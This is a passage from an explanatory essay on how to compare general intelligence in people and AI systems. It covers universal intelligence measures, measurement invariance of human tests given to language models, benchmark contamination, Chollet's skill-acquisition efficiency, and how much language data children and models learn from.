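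Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialize to some extent. But he claims that the brain's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, because the brain is approximately a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people, with real limits on memory, time and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims could be true, but Hassabis's doesn't help to compare agents, because a home computer from the 1980s could also compute anything computable given unlimited time and memory.

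People discussing AI online often defend human generality more modestly, by comparing people with other animals. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, while people can learn to build both, and thousands of other things. Chimpanzees share most of our DNA and have brains about a third the size of ours, but they learn far fewer domains. On this view, people are more general than other animals but not perfectly general. We learn to walk more easily than we learn calculus, and nobody can look at a securely scrambled code and work out in their head which text produced it.

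People wrote the list on which they beat chimpanzees, but it includes subjects like spaceflight, for which evolution prepared neither species, so people don't win only because the list suits their instincts. Culture explains part of the gap. Spaceflight took many people and centuries of accumulated knowledge, and a person who grew up without teachers or books wouldn't invent it. But culture doesn't explain the whole gap, because young chimpanzees raised among people don't learn algebra.

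### A weighting that doesn't refer to people

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition of intelligence that doesn't depend on human tasks. They described intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and wrote it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, any computable process that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment on a chosen reference computer. The sum covers every computable environment, so nobody has to choose which domains to include.

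The weight, 2^(−K(μ)), halves with each extra bit of program, so an environment that takes 10 more bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much. Because regular environments have short programs, they count for more than random ones, and the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply. But a program that simulated a courtroom or a family dinner would be extremely long, so the situations in which people need most of their intelligence count for almost nothing.

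Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Finding K(μ) requires checking that no shorter program generates the same environment. Some of those programs run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which ones will, so we can't always prove that a program is the shortest. In practice, a tester would use a finite sample of environments and a computable substitute for K, such as Levin's Kt, which was used to set the difficulty of the letter series.

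Goldfeder and colleagues reject the definition for a different reason: no finite system could do well in so many environments. But a scale can be useful even if nothing reaches the top.

A deeper problem is that the ranking can depend on the choice of reference computer. Suppose agent P always succeeds in environment 1 and always fails in environment 2, and agent Q does the opposite. On one computer, the shortest programs for the two environments are 10 and 20 bits long. P gets 2^(−10) and Q gets 2^(−20), so P scores 1,024 times as high. On another computer, environment 2 is almost a basic instruction, and the lengths are 20 and 10 bits, so Q scores 1,024 times as high.

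The weights given by two reference computers can differ only by a limited factor, because each computer can run a program that translates from the other. But if that translator is 100 bits long, the factor can be as large as 2^100. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that for any agent that follows a fixed program, some choice of computer puts its score as close to the maximum as one likes. Choosing a reference computer is therefore another way of choosing weights, and one could choose a computer on which human tasks have short programs. As with ordinary averages, one agent is sure to rank above another under every choice only if it dominates the other.

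### Does a score mean the same thing in both?

Even if everyone agreed on the domains and weights, a person and a model could earn the same score with different abilities. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* reported in 2025 that six language models averaged 81 per cent on five tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56 per cent for people. Every model scored more than one standard deviation above the human mean. The human scores came from the test designers' original samples. These results show that the models are better at answering the questions, but whether they have more emotional intelligence depends on whether the questions measure it in models as they do in people.

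Such scores would be comparable if the test had what psychologists call *measurement invariance*. A test is invariant between two groups if members with the same underlying ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. In symbols, F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ), where X is the score, ξ the ability, g the group and F the probability distribution of scores.

A bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? The answer is 5p, though many people say 10p. Someone new to the puzzle has to notice the trap and do the algebra. The puzzle has probably appeared many times in a language model's training data, so the model may recall the answer instead of working it out.

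Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, describe the score on a single question as X = α + λξ + ε. As in factor analysis, ξ is the ability, λ the loading and ε the noise. The intercept α is the expected score of someone of average ability. For the bat-and-ball question, suppose that α = 0.5 and λ = 0.2 among people, while α = 0.95 and λ = 0.01 among models. A person whose reasoning is two standard deviations above average then has an expected score of 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.90. A model whose reasoning is two standard deviations below average has a higher expected score, 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93, despite being a much weaker reasoner.

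If the loadings were equal and only the intercepts differed, the question would still measure reasoning in both groups. We could use it to make comparisons within each group, but models would score higher on average than people of equal reasoning ability, all by the same amount. A profile can place a model on a human percentile scale only if both the loadings and the intercepts match.

### Tests of invariance

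The most direct studies so far use questionnaires about personality and work. Sühr and colleagues use a standard personality test with an item on which respondents rate how "inventive" they are, which is supposed to measure open-mindedness. Among 470 people, open-mindedness explains about 36 per cent of the variation in answers to this item (a loading of 0.60). When they gave GPT-4 the test 100 times, the figure was 6 per cent (a loading of 0.25).

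The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 470 people differ in open-mindedness, while 100 runs of one model differ only because the model picks its words partly at random. One person who took the test 100 times might not produce a strong factor either. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is open to dispute, but add that the test was also not invariant when researchers created more variation, for example by giving the model different personas.

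*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarizes another 2023 experiment, which found a difference in intercepts. Three models tended to agree both with statements and with their opposites, which shifted their answers by up to 1.5 points.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) covers far more models. It used 37 as substitutes for survey respondents on questionnaires about work and compared the results with human data. The questions about work performance formed much the same groups as they do in people. But on average, 67 per cent of the pairs of subscales were too closely related to count as separate traits, compared with a third (4 of 12) in the human data. One general factor also explained 8 to 12 percentage points more of the shared variation than in people. A questionnaire that separates several traits in people may therefore measure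 something closer to one trait in models.

Ability tests might transfer better than questions about oneself, because their questions have correct answers, but the evidence on them is less direct. If an ability test measured the same thing in people and models, the questions that are hardest for people would also be hardest for models. *RIDE* (2025) estimated the difficulty of 2,000 mathematics questions from the answers of 35 models, and found a correlation of only 0.34 with people's difficulty ratings. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found little or no correlation between difficulty for people and for models on most of its datasets. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, most of the correlations were zero or negative.

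These results count against invariance, but not decisively, because ratings of difficulty are a poor substitute for people's actual success rates on the questions. When researchers tested people, as in the study by Haznitrama and colleagues, the strongest model's order of difficulty matched the human order well. The ability tests may be roughly invariant for some models but not for others.

A proper check would compare people and models question by question. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) makes a similar comparison between languages, using models that answer the same questions in each. It tests whether a question is harder in, say, Swahili than in English after allowing for how well the models do overall in each language. On a set of school arithmetic problems, an average of 48 per cent of questions failed this check, and on MMLU 32 per cent did. The typical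 shift in difficulty changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points. Since translation alone has this much effect, replacing models with people probably has some effect too.

Researchers would need many people's answers to each question to run the same check between people and models. Simulating the people would be cheaper but risky. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) had language models answer a questionnaire on computer skills as if they were various people. Among real respondents, 14 per cent gave the lowest answer to every question, but none of the simulated ones did. This is also a reason for caution about Romero and colleagues' human scale, which relies on a language model's estimates of people's success rates. Estimating a success rate is a different task from role-playing a person, but both methods could leave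 out people with very little skill.

### What a score predicts

Sühr and colleagues compare giving human tests to AI with attaching a heart monitor to a robot arm, which may produce a number even though the arm has no pulse. They want researchers to stop using human tests on AI and develop new ones for traits in which AI systems differ. Abandoning human tests goes too far if the aim is only to compare performance. "The model outscored 90 per cent of people on this test" can be true whether or not the test is invariant. Invariance matters when someone uses the score to infer what else the model can do.

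Passing the bar exam is a sign that a person has other professional skills, such as checking that a case exists before citing it. A language model can pass the exam without having this habit. Sühr and colleagues mention three American lawyers whom a judge punished for citing cases that an AI had invented. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with tests of attitudes in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* They gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality, and the scores didn't match the models' behaviour in practical tasks. Some correlations were even negative. Ability tests seem to predict more, since models' benchmark averages were a fair guide to their average scores on Haznitrama and colleagues' tests. But any link between a test score and other skills or behaviour has to be checked in models, even if it is well established in people.

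People and AI systems can still differ when the units of measurement seem neutral. One popular measure of AI progress is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes with 50 per cent success. Mineault and colleagues also look at the shorter length it completes with 80 per cent success. For leading models since GPT-4, this is about 0.2 of the 50 per cent length, and for people it is 0.04. If a person and a model each complete half of all ten-hour tasks, the model completes 80 per cent of two-hour tasks, while the person reaches 80 per cent only on 24-minute tasks. On tasks longer than ten hours, the person is ahead. If success falls along a Weibull curve, a standard way to describe how long things last before they fail, the person completes about 32 per cent of 40-hour tasks and the model about 16 per cent.

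### Contamination, wording and tools

The bat-and-ball problem is a mild case of *contamination*, which occurs when a model sees test material during training. Kearns lists it among several reasons benchmark scores misrepresent what models can do. If a model can solve half of all new questions and has memorized the answers to 30 per cent of a test, it will score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65 per cent. Contamination can also change the shape of a profile, because some subjects have far more published questions than others. People practise on old exam papers too, but they can read far less than a model does in training.

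Keeping the questions secret prevents exact copies from leaking, but a secret question may still closely resemble a published one. Testers can also change details that shouldn't matter. Kearns cites studies in which rewording questions, or just changing the names in arithmetic problems, caused large shifts in models' scores. A lower score on the changed version suggests that the model relied partly on recall. People should also take both versions, in case the new one is harder for everybody.

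Researchers can also control what a model has learned, which they can't do with people. Sühr and colleagues suggest training models on the same data, or giving each one extra practice at the type of task being tested. This would make comparisons between models fairer, but it wouldn't tell us how much practice a person should get.

Models can answer the same question differently even when its wording stays the same. In 2024, *The performance of ChatGPT and Bing on a computerized adaptive test* found that the two chatbots changed their answers to about 42 per cent of the verbal questions they received more than once. Sometimes they gave a correct answer in one session and an answer that wasn't among the options in the next. Both chatbots are long out of date, but the problem remains. Designers of human tests assume that most of the variation in scores comes from differences between people,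 not from one person answering differently each time.

The number of attempts also matters when a model is inconsistent. Suppose two models average 60 per cent on a test, but one has a 60 per cent chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt, while the other always gets the same 60 per cent of questions right. If five attempts are allowed and the best one counts, the first model scores about 99 per cent (1 − 0.4⁵) and the second still scores 60. People usually get one attempt, so a model's best result out of several isn't comparable with theirs.

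Burnell and colleagues would give people and AI the same instructions, but the same text sets each a slightly different task. A person has to see the letters and recognize the words, while a language model receives the text as ready-made tokens. Burnell and colleagues describe this as an easier version of reading, although it also contributes to models' trouble with spelling. The researchers propose that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on a page.

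They also have practical reasons for preferring to test whole systems, tools included, since developers often don't reveal how a product works and its parts may be impossible to separate. They add that the brain has specialized modules too, and nobody tests people with some of them removed. This argument is good if the goal is to learn what a product will do, but weaker if the score is supposed to measure one ability, because a tool can replace that ability.

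Giving people the same tools doesn't always make the comparison fair. A model that can run code may solve a counting puzzle by writing a short program, but most adults in a representative sample can't program, so the tool is useless to them. Allowing the tool makes the test partly a measure of programming skill, but removing it means the model tested is no longer the system that people use. Testing both people and models with and without the tool would show how much of the gap between them comes from access to the tool and how much from knowing how to use it.

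## How could sample efficiency enter the definition?

A person and a model can get equal scores on a test taken under the same conditions despite different amounts of practice, as with agent A and its twin in the first section. A profile of present skill can therefore mislead about how they would do in a domain new to both.

If Anyone Builds It's *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* advises judging generality by how much something learns rather than how much it knows. It gives the example of two people who move to a new town. Alice memorizes the routes to her office, the grocery store and the hardware store, while Beth studies a map. Alice may even be a little faster on her three routes, but Beth will be better at getting anywhere else. A test that covered only those three routes would give them much the same profile.

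Among people, high skill is good evidence of an ability to learn. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, points out that nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it and could probably have learned many other things. The same inference fails for a program, because its developers can give it skill without giving it an ability to learn. They can build in knowledge by hand, as the engineers of Deep Blue did, or add training data. Chollet imagines a program that stores a vast number of situations from a video game, each paired with a suitable action. In a new situation, it copies the action from the most similar stored one. With enough data, it could master the game without being any better prepared for other games.

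His real example is OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days of its public release. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet therefore defines the intelligence of a system as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a ...", relative to what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how far the tasks departed from that experience. He separates the learner from the "skill program" it produces. In training, the learner responds to a series of situations, gets feedback and updates itself. It then produces the skill program, which is fixed and faces new situations without further help. The program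 has the skill, but the definition measures the intelligence of the learner. For example, if the learner is a method for training neural networks, the definition applies to the method rather than to the finished network.

The formula is

I = Avg_T [ ω × θ × Σ_C p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

Avg_T is the average over the tasks T in the scope. The sum covers only the courses of training that bring the system to the required skill.

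| Part | Meaning | How to measure it in practice |
|---|---|---|
| T | A task in the scope | The investigator chooses the list |
| ω | The value of being able to do the task | The investigator chooses it |
| θ | The skill that counts as solving the task | A pass mark on an ordinary test |
| C and p(C) | A course of training, and the chance that the system goes through it | Repeated training runs |
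| GD | Generalization difficulty, or how far the test goes beyond the training | Only through substitutes |
| P | Priors, or relevant knowledge at the start | No general method exists |
| E | Experience, or relevant new information during training | Roughly, by counting examples |

Difficulty, priors and experience are all fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Suppose this program is 1,000 bits long. If someone with a copy of the untrained system would need only 800 more bits to write the program down, the system's priors are 200/1,000 = 0.2. If training then supplies 300 bits of relevant information that the system didn't have, its experience is 300/1,000 = 0.3.

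Chollet measures generalization difficulty by taking the shortest program that performs perfectly in the training situations and finding how much of the real solution is still missing. If 600 of its 1,000 bits are missing, even with a copy of the untrained system available, the difficulty is 0.6. (Chollet describes this as the fraction that the training solution explains, but his formula gives the fraction it leaves unexplained, which is what the argument requires.) The task then contributes 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1.2, multiplied by its value and the skill level.

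A slower learner with the same priors might need to go through the same material three times before absorbing any of it. Each pass would count, because the information would still be new to the learner, so its experience would be 0.9 and its ratio 0.6 / 1.1, or about 0.55. Irrelevant knowledge barely lowers the ratio, since speaking Portuguese, for example, doesn't give a chess student larger priors for chess.

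Chollet uses three labelled numbers to show why a simple rule that fits the training data may not be enough. A learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". One of the shortest rules that fits both is "true if above zero", but it misclassifies the next number, −0.1, which is also "true". A longer program that stores both training numbers and copies the label of the nearest one classifies −0.1 correctly. When the shortest rule works on the test, the difficulty is zero, and the task adds nothing to the system's measured intelligence, however quickly the system learned.

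On a fixed list of tasks, any task the system never learns contributes zero, so breadth raises the result. But the formula is still a weighted average. As with an average of skills, high scores on some tasks can compensate for low scores on others, and the result depends on the weights chosen. Chollet agrees that the values of the tasks are subjective.

### Getting numbers out of the definition

Legg and Hutter's measure is impossible to calculate because it also depends on the length of the shortest program. Anyone who wants a number has to replace that length with something computable or design a test that holds it constant.

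Difficulty is the easier of the two unknowns to handle this way. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) builds a family of small artificial worlds from combinations of rules, and sets the difficulty by how many rules, and which ones, the learner doesn't see in training. This makes generalization measurable within the family. But even the hardest of its four levels is only a small step towards broad generalization, and nobody can count the unseen rules in a real task such as a lawsuit.

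Chollet thinks that fully quantifying priors is "generally impractical", and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. For comparisons with people, he proposes tests that require only "core knowledge". This is a term from a theory in developmental psychology, which holds that people are born with basic assumptions about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and geometry. A fair test would avoid words, arrows and anything else that people have to learn.

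He designed the original ARC puzzles to meet these conditions. Each puzzle has about three examples of a coloured grid and its transformed version, and the test-taker has three attempts to transform a new grid. Some of the puzzles are secret. The score is the percentage of puzzles solved and isn't calculated from the formula. ARC is meant to hold priors and experience constant and then measure skill.

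This works only if test-takers haven't practiced on thousands of similar puzzles. Aguilera Briones raises a different worry, that a definition so closely tied to one class of abstract puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles. If so, a profile would need to test learning, like skill, in many domains.

### A separate score

The simplest way to include sample efficiency is to score it separately in the profile. Burnell and colleagues do this by making learning one of their ten faculties. The other nine scores keep their ordinary meaning, and a reader can easily see whether a capable system is a poor learner.

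Two other works support distinguishing skill from learning. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) considers a language model that reliably solves a class of problems but can no longer learn because its developers have permanently fixed its parameters. The paper still counts the model as intelligent in that domain and treats Chollet's efficiency as a separate dimension. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, one speaker doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence.

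A single score for learning has the drawback of treating learning as one ability. Someone may pick up languages quickly and dance steps slowly, and an average of the two speeds predicts neither well. The score also depends on how much practice the test allows.

### Dividing skill by what it cost

Chollet's formula instead puts priors and experience in the denominator. *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence* (Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into the g-index, a number that a computer can calculate.

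They gave language models requests in English, such as a request to search the web and save the results to a file. The models had to write a small program for each, in the form of a diagram of connected steps. Performance, θ, is the similarity between a model's program and a reference program, from 0 to 1. The distance Ω, also from 0 to 1, measures how much the reference program differs from the nearest program in a domain of the training set. Each task contributes

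√( e^(12θ) × Σ W × e^(10Ω) / (ρ + E) )

and the g-index is the average over tasks. The sum runs over the domains in the training set. The weight W falls as the number of training examples in a domain grows, E is the logarithm of the computation used in training, and ρ stands for priors.

The researchers trained four existing models on 16 domains. The table shows the best result for each, with computation in units of 10¹⁵ operations. The number in a model's name is its parameter count.

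| Model | Training examples | Computation | Performance | g-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-345M | 2,560 | 128 | 0.697 | 7,903 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 2,560 | 8,969 | 0.682 | 6,421 |
| GPT2-1.5B | 5,120 | 5,927 | 0.708 | 6,390 |
| GPT2-774M | 2,560 | 1,517 | 0.620 | 4,872 |

The smallest model ranks first. GPT2-1.5B wrote slightly better programs, but it used twice as many examples and 46 times as much computation. The formula's constants determine how much each of these factors counts, and Venkatasubramanian and colleagues chose them based on trends in their own experiments. With these constants, using 46 times as much computation lowers the index by only about 15 per cent, which a gain of 0.03 in performance would cancel. Other constants could put GPT2-1.5B first.

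A more serious flaw is that almost all of the formula's credit for difficulty comes from training domains that have nothing to do with the task. For example, a new web-search task has a distance of about 0.03 from other web searches and 0.85 from scheduling tasks. The corresponding difficulty factors are about 1.4 and 5,000, and the formula sums them. Training on another unrelated domain would therefore raise a model's index even if its programs got no better, which is the opposite of what a measure of efficiency should do. Counting only the nearest domain would fix this.

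### Reporting the learning curve

Each score in a profile could be replaced with a learning curve, which shows skill as a function of the amount of practice. This avoids deciding in advance how to weigh skill against practice.

Suppose Learner A scores 80 per cent after 10 examples and never improves, while Learner B scores 40 per cent after 10 examples and 95 per cent after 10,000. (These learners are unrelated to agents A and B in earlier examples.) If Learner B gains the same amount, about 18 points, with every tenfold increase in examples, the two learners' curves are as follows.

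| Examples | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Learner B | 40% | 58% | 77% | 95% |

The curves cross at about 1,500 examples. Learner A is the better choice for diagnosing a disease with a few dozen known cases, while Learner B is better for reading handwritten addresses, where examples are plentiful.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) uses a similar pair of students to argue that learning efficiency assumes a constant rate of learning, which real learners don't have. The different ways of comparing the two learners show that this is a good objection to any single figure for efficiency.

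| Comparison | Learner A | Learner B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score after 10 examples | 80 | 40 | A |
| Score after 10,000 examples | 80 | 95 | B |
| Best score divided by examples needed | 8 | 0.0095 | A |
| Examples needed to reach 80% | 10 | About 1,500 | A |
| Examples needed to reach 90% | Never reaches it | About 5,300 | B |
| Average score, if every tenfold increase counts equally | 80 | 68 | A |
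| Average score, if every extra example counts equally | 80 | 87 | B |

(The averages cover the range from 10 to 10,000 examples.)

Chollet says that a fair comparison needs a fixed level of skill that every system in it can reach. For these two learners, that rules out any level above 80 per cent. Learner A wins at every remaining level above 40 per cent, and Learner B's higher ceiling never affects the result. Chollet treats the highest skill a system can reach as a separate property, its "potential", so the ceiling would be part of his full description of the pair but not of his comparison of their intelligence.

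Averaging over the curve doesn't settle the ranking either, since the last two rows of the table use the same curves and give opposite rankings. The result depends on how the average weights different amounts of data, just as the ranking of A and B in the first section depended on the domain weights. An investigator therefore has to state a data budget or publish the curve. Scoring ten domains at three budgets would produce 30 numbers, which is still manageable.

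The investigator should also say which resource the budget limits. Chollet's measure concerns information, but he notes that one could also count computation, time, energy or the risks taken while learning. A system that uses one of these efficiently may not use the others efficiently. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that systems with similar accuracy on ARC puzzles differ in cost efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand, and takes this as support for Chollet's approach. But a system that is cheap to run may have needed more training data than an expensive one. *On the universal definition of intelligence* similarly confuses two kinds of efficiency. It objects that the definition would place AI far above people because AI can memorize hundreds of thousands of items quickly, but that speed doesn't measure how much a system learns from each example.

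### Fast learners who know little

Dividing skill by experience can rank a novice above an expert. One version of Chollet's formula uses each system's own best skill instead of a fixed pass mark. Suppose a novice's best score is 30, with priors and experience totaling 0.1, and an expert's is 95, with priors and experience totaling 1. If everything else is equal, the novice gets 30/0.1 = 300 and the expert gets 95/1 = 95.

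The version with a fixed pass mark avoids this because a novice who never reaches the mark gets zero. The other version could also avoid it by giving low levels of skill almost no value. Either way, someone has to decide how much skill a learner needs before efficiency counts.

Chollet would say that the novice may well be more intelligent, since he distinguishes intelligence from skill. *On the universal definition of intelligence* objects that children learn faster than adults, according to many studies, so this definition would mean that people become less intelligent as they grow up. Adults do learn some things much faster, such as tax law, but this doesn't help Chollet much because their advantage comes largely from prior knowledge, which his formula discounts. His better defence is that psychologists already accept that fluid intelligence declines during adulthood. However, they don't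 put its peak in early childhood, so a definition that did would still conflict with ordinary usage.

### What did the learner know already?

No learner starts from nothing, so learning curves are less objective than their starting point of zero examples makes them look. If Learner A had already studied 5,000 closely related examples, then counting those, it would have needed 5,010 to reach 80 per cent, and Learner B, with about 1,500, would be the faster learner.

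Venkatasubramanian and colleagues set priors to a negligible constant for all their models, although each had already been trained extensively on text. They acknowledge the difficulty and suggest estimating a prior's value by comparing a system's g-index with and without it, which would be possible for software but not for a person. They also ask whether human priors, which built up over thousands of years, should have infinite weight. That would make the denominator of the g-index infinite and give every person a g-index of zero.

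Chollet's solution is to count only knowledge as a prior. Inborn strategies for learning don't count against a learner, because in his view they are the intelligence that the test is meant to measure. But he can't draw a sharp line between knowledge and learning strategies. He mentions the brain's machinery for navigating in two dimensions, which could be either inborn knowledge about space or a specialized way of learning about it. This machinery would lower a person's measured intelligence if it counted as knowledge and raise it if it counted as a way of learning.

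This problem is smaller when comparing two models with the same pretraining, or two people with similar schooling. It is worst when comparing a person with a model, which is the comparison most readers of such figures want.

### Counting efficiency twice

Someone might combine the approaches by keeping learning as a separate score and also dividing the overall score by the data used. Suppose two systems each score 60 in nine domains, but one scores 80 for learning and the other scores 40 and used twice as much data. Their averages are 62 and 58. Dividing by data, with the faster learner's data as one unit, gives 62 and 29, a ratio of 2.14. The difference in data alone would give a ratio of 2. The learning score adds little to the ratio because it is only a tenth of the average. If it were half, the averages would be 70 and 50, and the ratio after dividing by data would be 2.8.

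Some double counting can occur even without a divisor. If two systems trained on the same data, the faster learner will tend to have higher skill scores, so a separate learning score counts its faster learning a second time. This matters if someone adds the scores into a total, but not if they stay separate in a profile, because they measure different things.

### Who needs to know how fast a system learns?

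Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure when the only aim is to do the task as specified. A patient choosing a surgeon, for example, cares how well the operation will go, not how many operations the surgeon needed for practice. But skill is not enough, he argues, when a system has to deal with situations its makers didn't plan for, as a household robot or a personal assistant does.

Goldfeder and colleagues use this to argue against checklists of skills. The possible skills are practically unlimited, so testing them one at a time would never end. They propose judging AI by how quickly it learns new skills. Their goal is a system that can learn to do any human task better than people do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They don't define "useful", so it remains unclear which domains count.

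Their argument supports a stronger claim, that only learning speed can predict how a system will do on tasks nobody has listed. This is partly true. A score on a known task shows how well a system does that task, but if its developers produced the skill by training on a lot of data, it may help little on other tasks. Beth's map helps her reach places that were on neither her list nor Alice's.

But "only" is too strong, because present skills also predict performance on new tasks, as Kearns found with language models, and a wide range of skills gives any learner more to build on. Learning speed also has the problem of lists, since testers have to measure it on particular tasks, and a system that learns new grid puzzles from three examples may need thousands to learn a firm's accounts. For both skills and learning speed, how well results on the tested tasks predict results on later ones is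 an empirical question. So far the evidence for such predictions is better for skills, largely because researchers have tested many more systems on them.

Learning deserves more weight when the work changes often. A post office can judge address-reading software by its accuracy on addresses. A company that gives an assistant a new kind of job every week would do better to test it on several of the company's own jobs that are unfamiliar to it, give it the same ten examples a new employee would get, and record its score after each example.

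## Do people learn from less data than AI systems?

We can count all the data a learner has had since birth or the start of training, or only the extra data it needs for one new task. A new employee who gets ten examples from a company has already learned from twenty or more years of conversation, school and work, and an AI assistant given the same ten examples has already been trained on an enormous amount of text. People need far less data in total, at least in words. Measured by the extra data needed for a new task, the best models of 2026 have caught up with people on one well-known test.

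### A lifetime of words

In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, Frank (2023) gives rough upper and lower limits on how much language people hear and read. A child surrounded by talk hears about a million words a month, and a child in a quiet home hears about 100,000. By age five, the first child has heard 60 million words and the second 6 million. A 20-year-old from the quiet home who doesn't read has heard about 30 million, while one from the talkative home who reads two or three books a week may have heard or read 400 million.

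Measurements fall within these limits. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) uses transcripts of 42 children to estimate that adults direct about 1,537 words an hour at a child, or 561,000 a month if the child is awake and in company for 12 hours a day. In *Growing Up in a Digital World*, recordings of 84 two-year-olds contained an average of 17,267 adult words a day, or about 525,000 a month. The child who heard the most words heard eight times as many as the child who heard the fewest.

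The figures for models are less certain because many companies keep the size of their training sets secret. Frank gives 500 billion tokens for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. *The sample efficiency black hole*, an online essay from June 2026, estimates that current leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, compared with about 200 million for a person by adulthood. The table shows how many times more text a model gets than a person.

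| Model's training text | Person with 30 million words | Person with 200 million | Person with 400 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 billion tokens (GPT-3) | 17,000 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| 10 trillion tokens | 330,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| 100 trillion tokens | 3.3 million | 500,000 | 250,000 |

(A token is often only part of a word, so the ratios are slightly too high.)

The gap has grown since GPT-3 because training sets are now at least 20 times larger. It is so wide that an index dividing skill by lifetime data would hardly depend on skill. In the earlier example, the model had a mean score of 60 and the lawyer 42.5. If the model had read 10 trillion tokens and the lawyer 200 million words, dividing each score by the amount read would put the lawyer ahead by a factor of about 35,000.

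### Models on a child's ration of text

Researchers can test how much of the gap is necessary by training models on as little text as a child gets. The BabyLM Challenge has invited them to do this since 2023. Its two main tracks limit the training text to 10 million and 100 million words (*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, 2026). The larger limit is based on an estimate that children are exposed to 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12 (*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, 2025). Most of the text the organizers provide is transcribed speech, and about 40 per cent of the text comes from sources intended or suitable for children.

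The limit is looser than it sounds because a model may go through its text ten times, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains, so it can read a billion words in total. Children, by contrast, hear most sentences once. There is also no limit on the model's computation.

Many of the tests concern grammar. The best known, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", and a model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one. Other tests cover knowledge of the world and keeping track of objects in a story. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists two measures of "human likeness" in the 2026 round. One compares the words a model predicts poorly with the words that slow down human readers, and the other compares the order in which models and children learn words.

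The 2025 round had separate rankings for language tasks and human likeness. The winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track learns by filling in hidden words, and it changes which words it hides during training. Other strong entries combined filling in hidden words with ordinary next-word prediction. The 2026 round added more languages (*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026), but its organizers don't appear to have published the results yet.

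BabyLM has shown that models can learn much of a language's syntax from about as many words as a ten-year-old has encountered, but they haven't learned to reason like a ten-year-old. Frank wrote in 2023 that models trained on human amounts of data could at best produce incoherent text and couldn't learn a new task from instructions, whereas even a child who has heard little language can learn a board game at school. Part of the difference may come from the tests, because researchers tend to give children simple tasks with a lot of help and models hard tasks with none.

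Children also seem to learn differently from language models. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* found that children learn more words from the same amount of extra speech later on than they did earlier, and that models show no such acceleration. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on the speech that individual children had heard, and concluded that the speech's composition and coverage matter as well as its quantity.

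### Sight, touch and action

Children see and touch the things that people talk to them about, and a count of words leaves this out. Estimates of how much data it adds differ enormously. *The sample efficiency black hole* puts the total, with the senses included, at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens would still have had far more data than most people. *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on*, a forum post, converts the raw signals from all the senses into text at five characters per token, and gets about 1,000 trillion tokens a year and nearly 32,000 trillion by the age of 30. By that count, people train on hundreds of times more data than any model.

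According to the forum post, its figure is a high upper bound and most of the data is probably compressible. Someone who looks at a wall for an hour receives a lot of raw signal but learns almost nothing. If only new and relevant information counts, as in Chollet's formula, the true figure must be much lower, but nobody has measured it. The claim that people learn from less data is therefore well supported for language, but not for data in general.

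*The sample efficiency black hole* replies that the senses can't explain human intelligence, because blind people and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else. But a blind child still hears, touches and moves around, so this shows only that people can manage without one of these senses, not without all of them. The essay adds that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words, but it gives no estimate, and a child whose parents sign gets plenty of language from signing.

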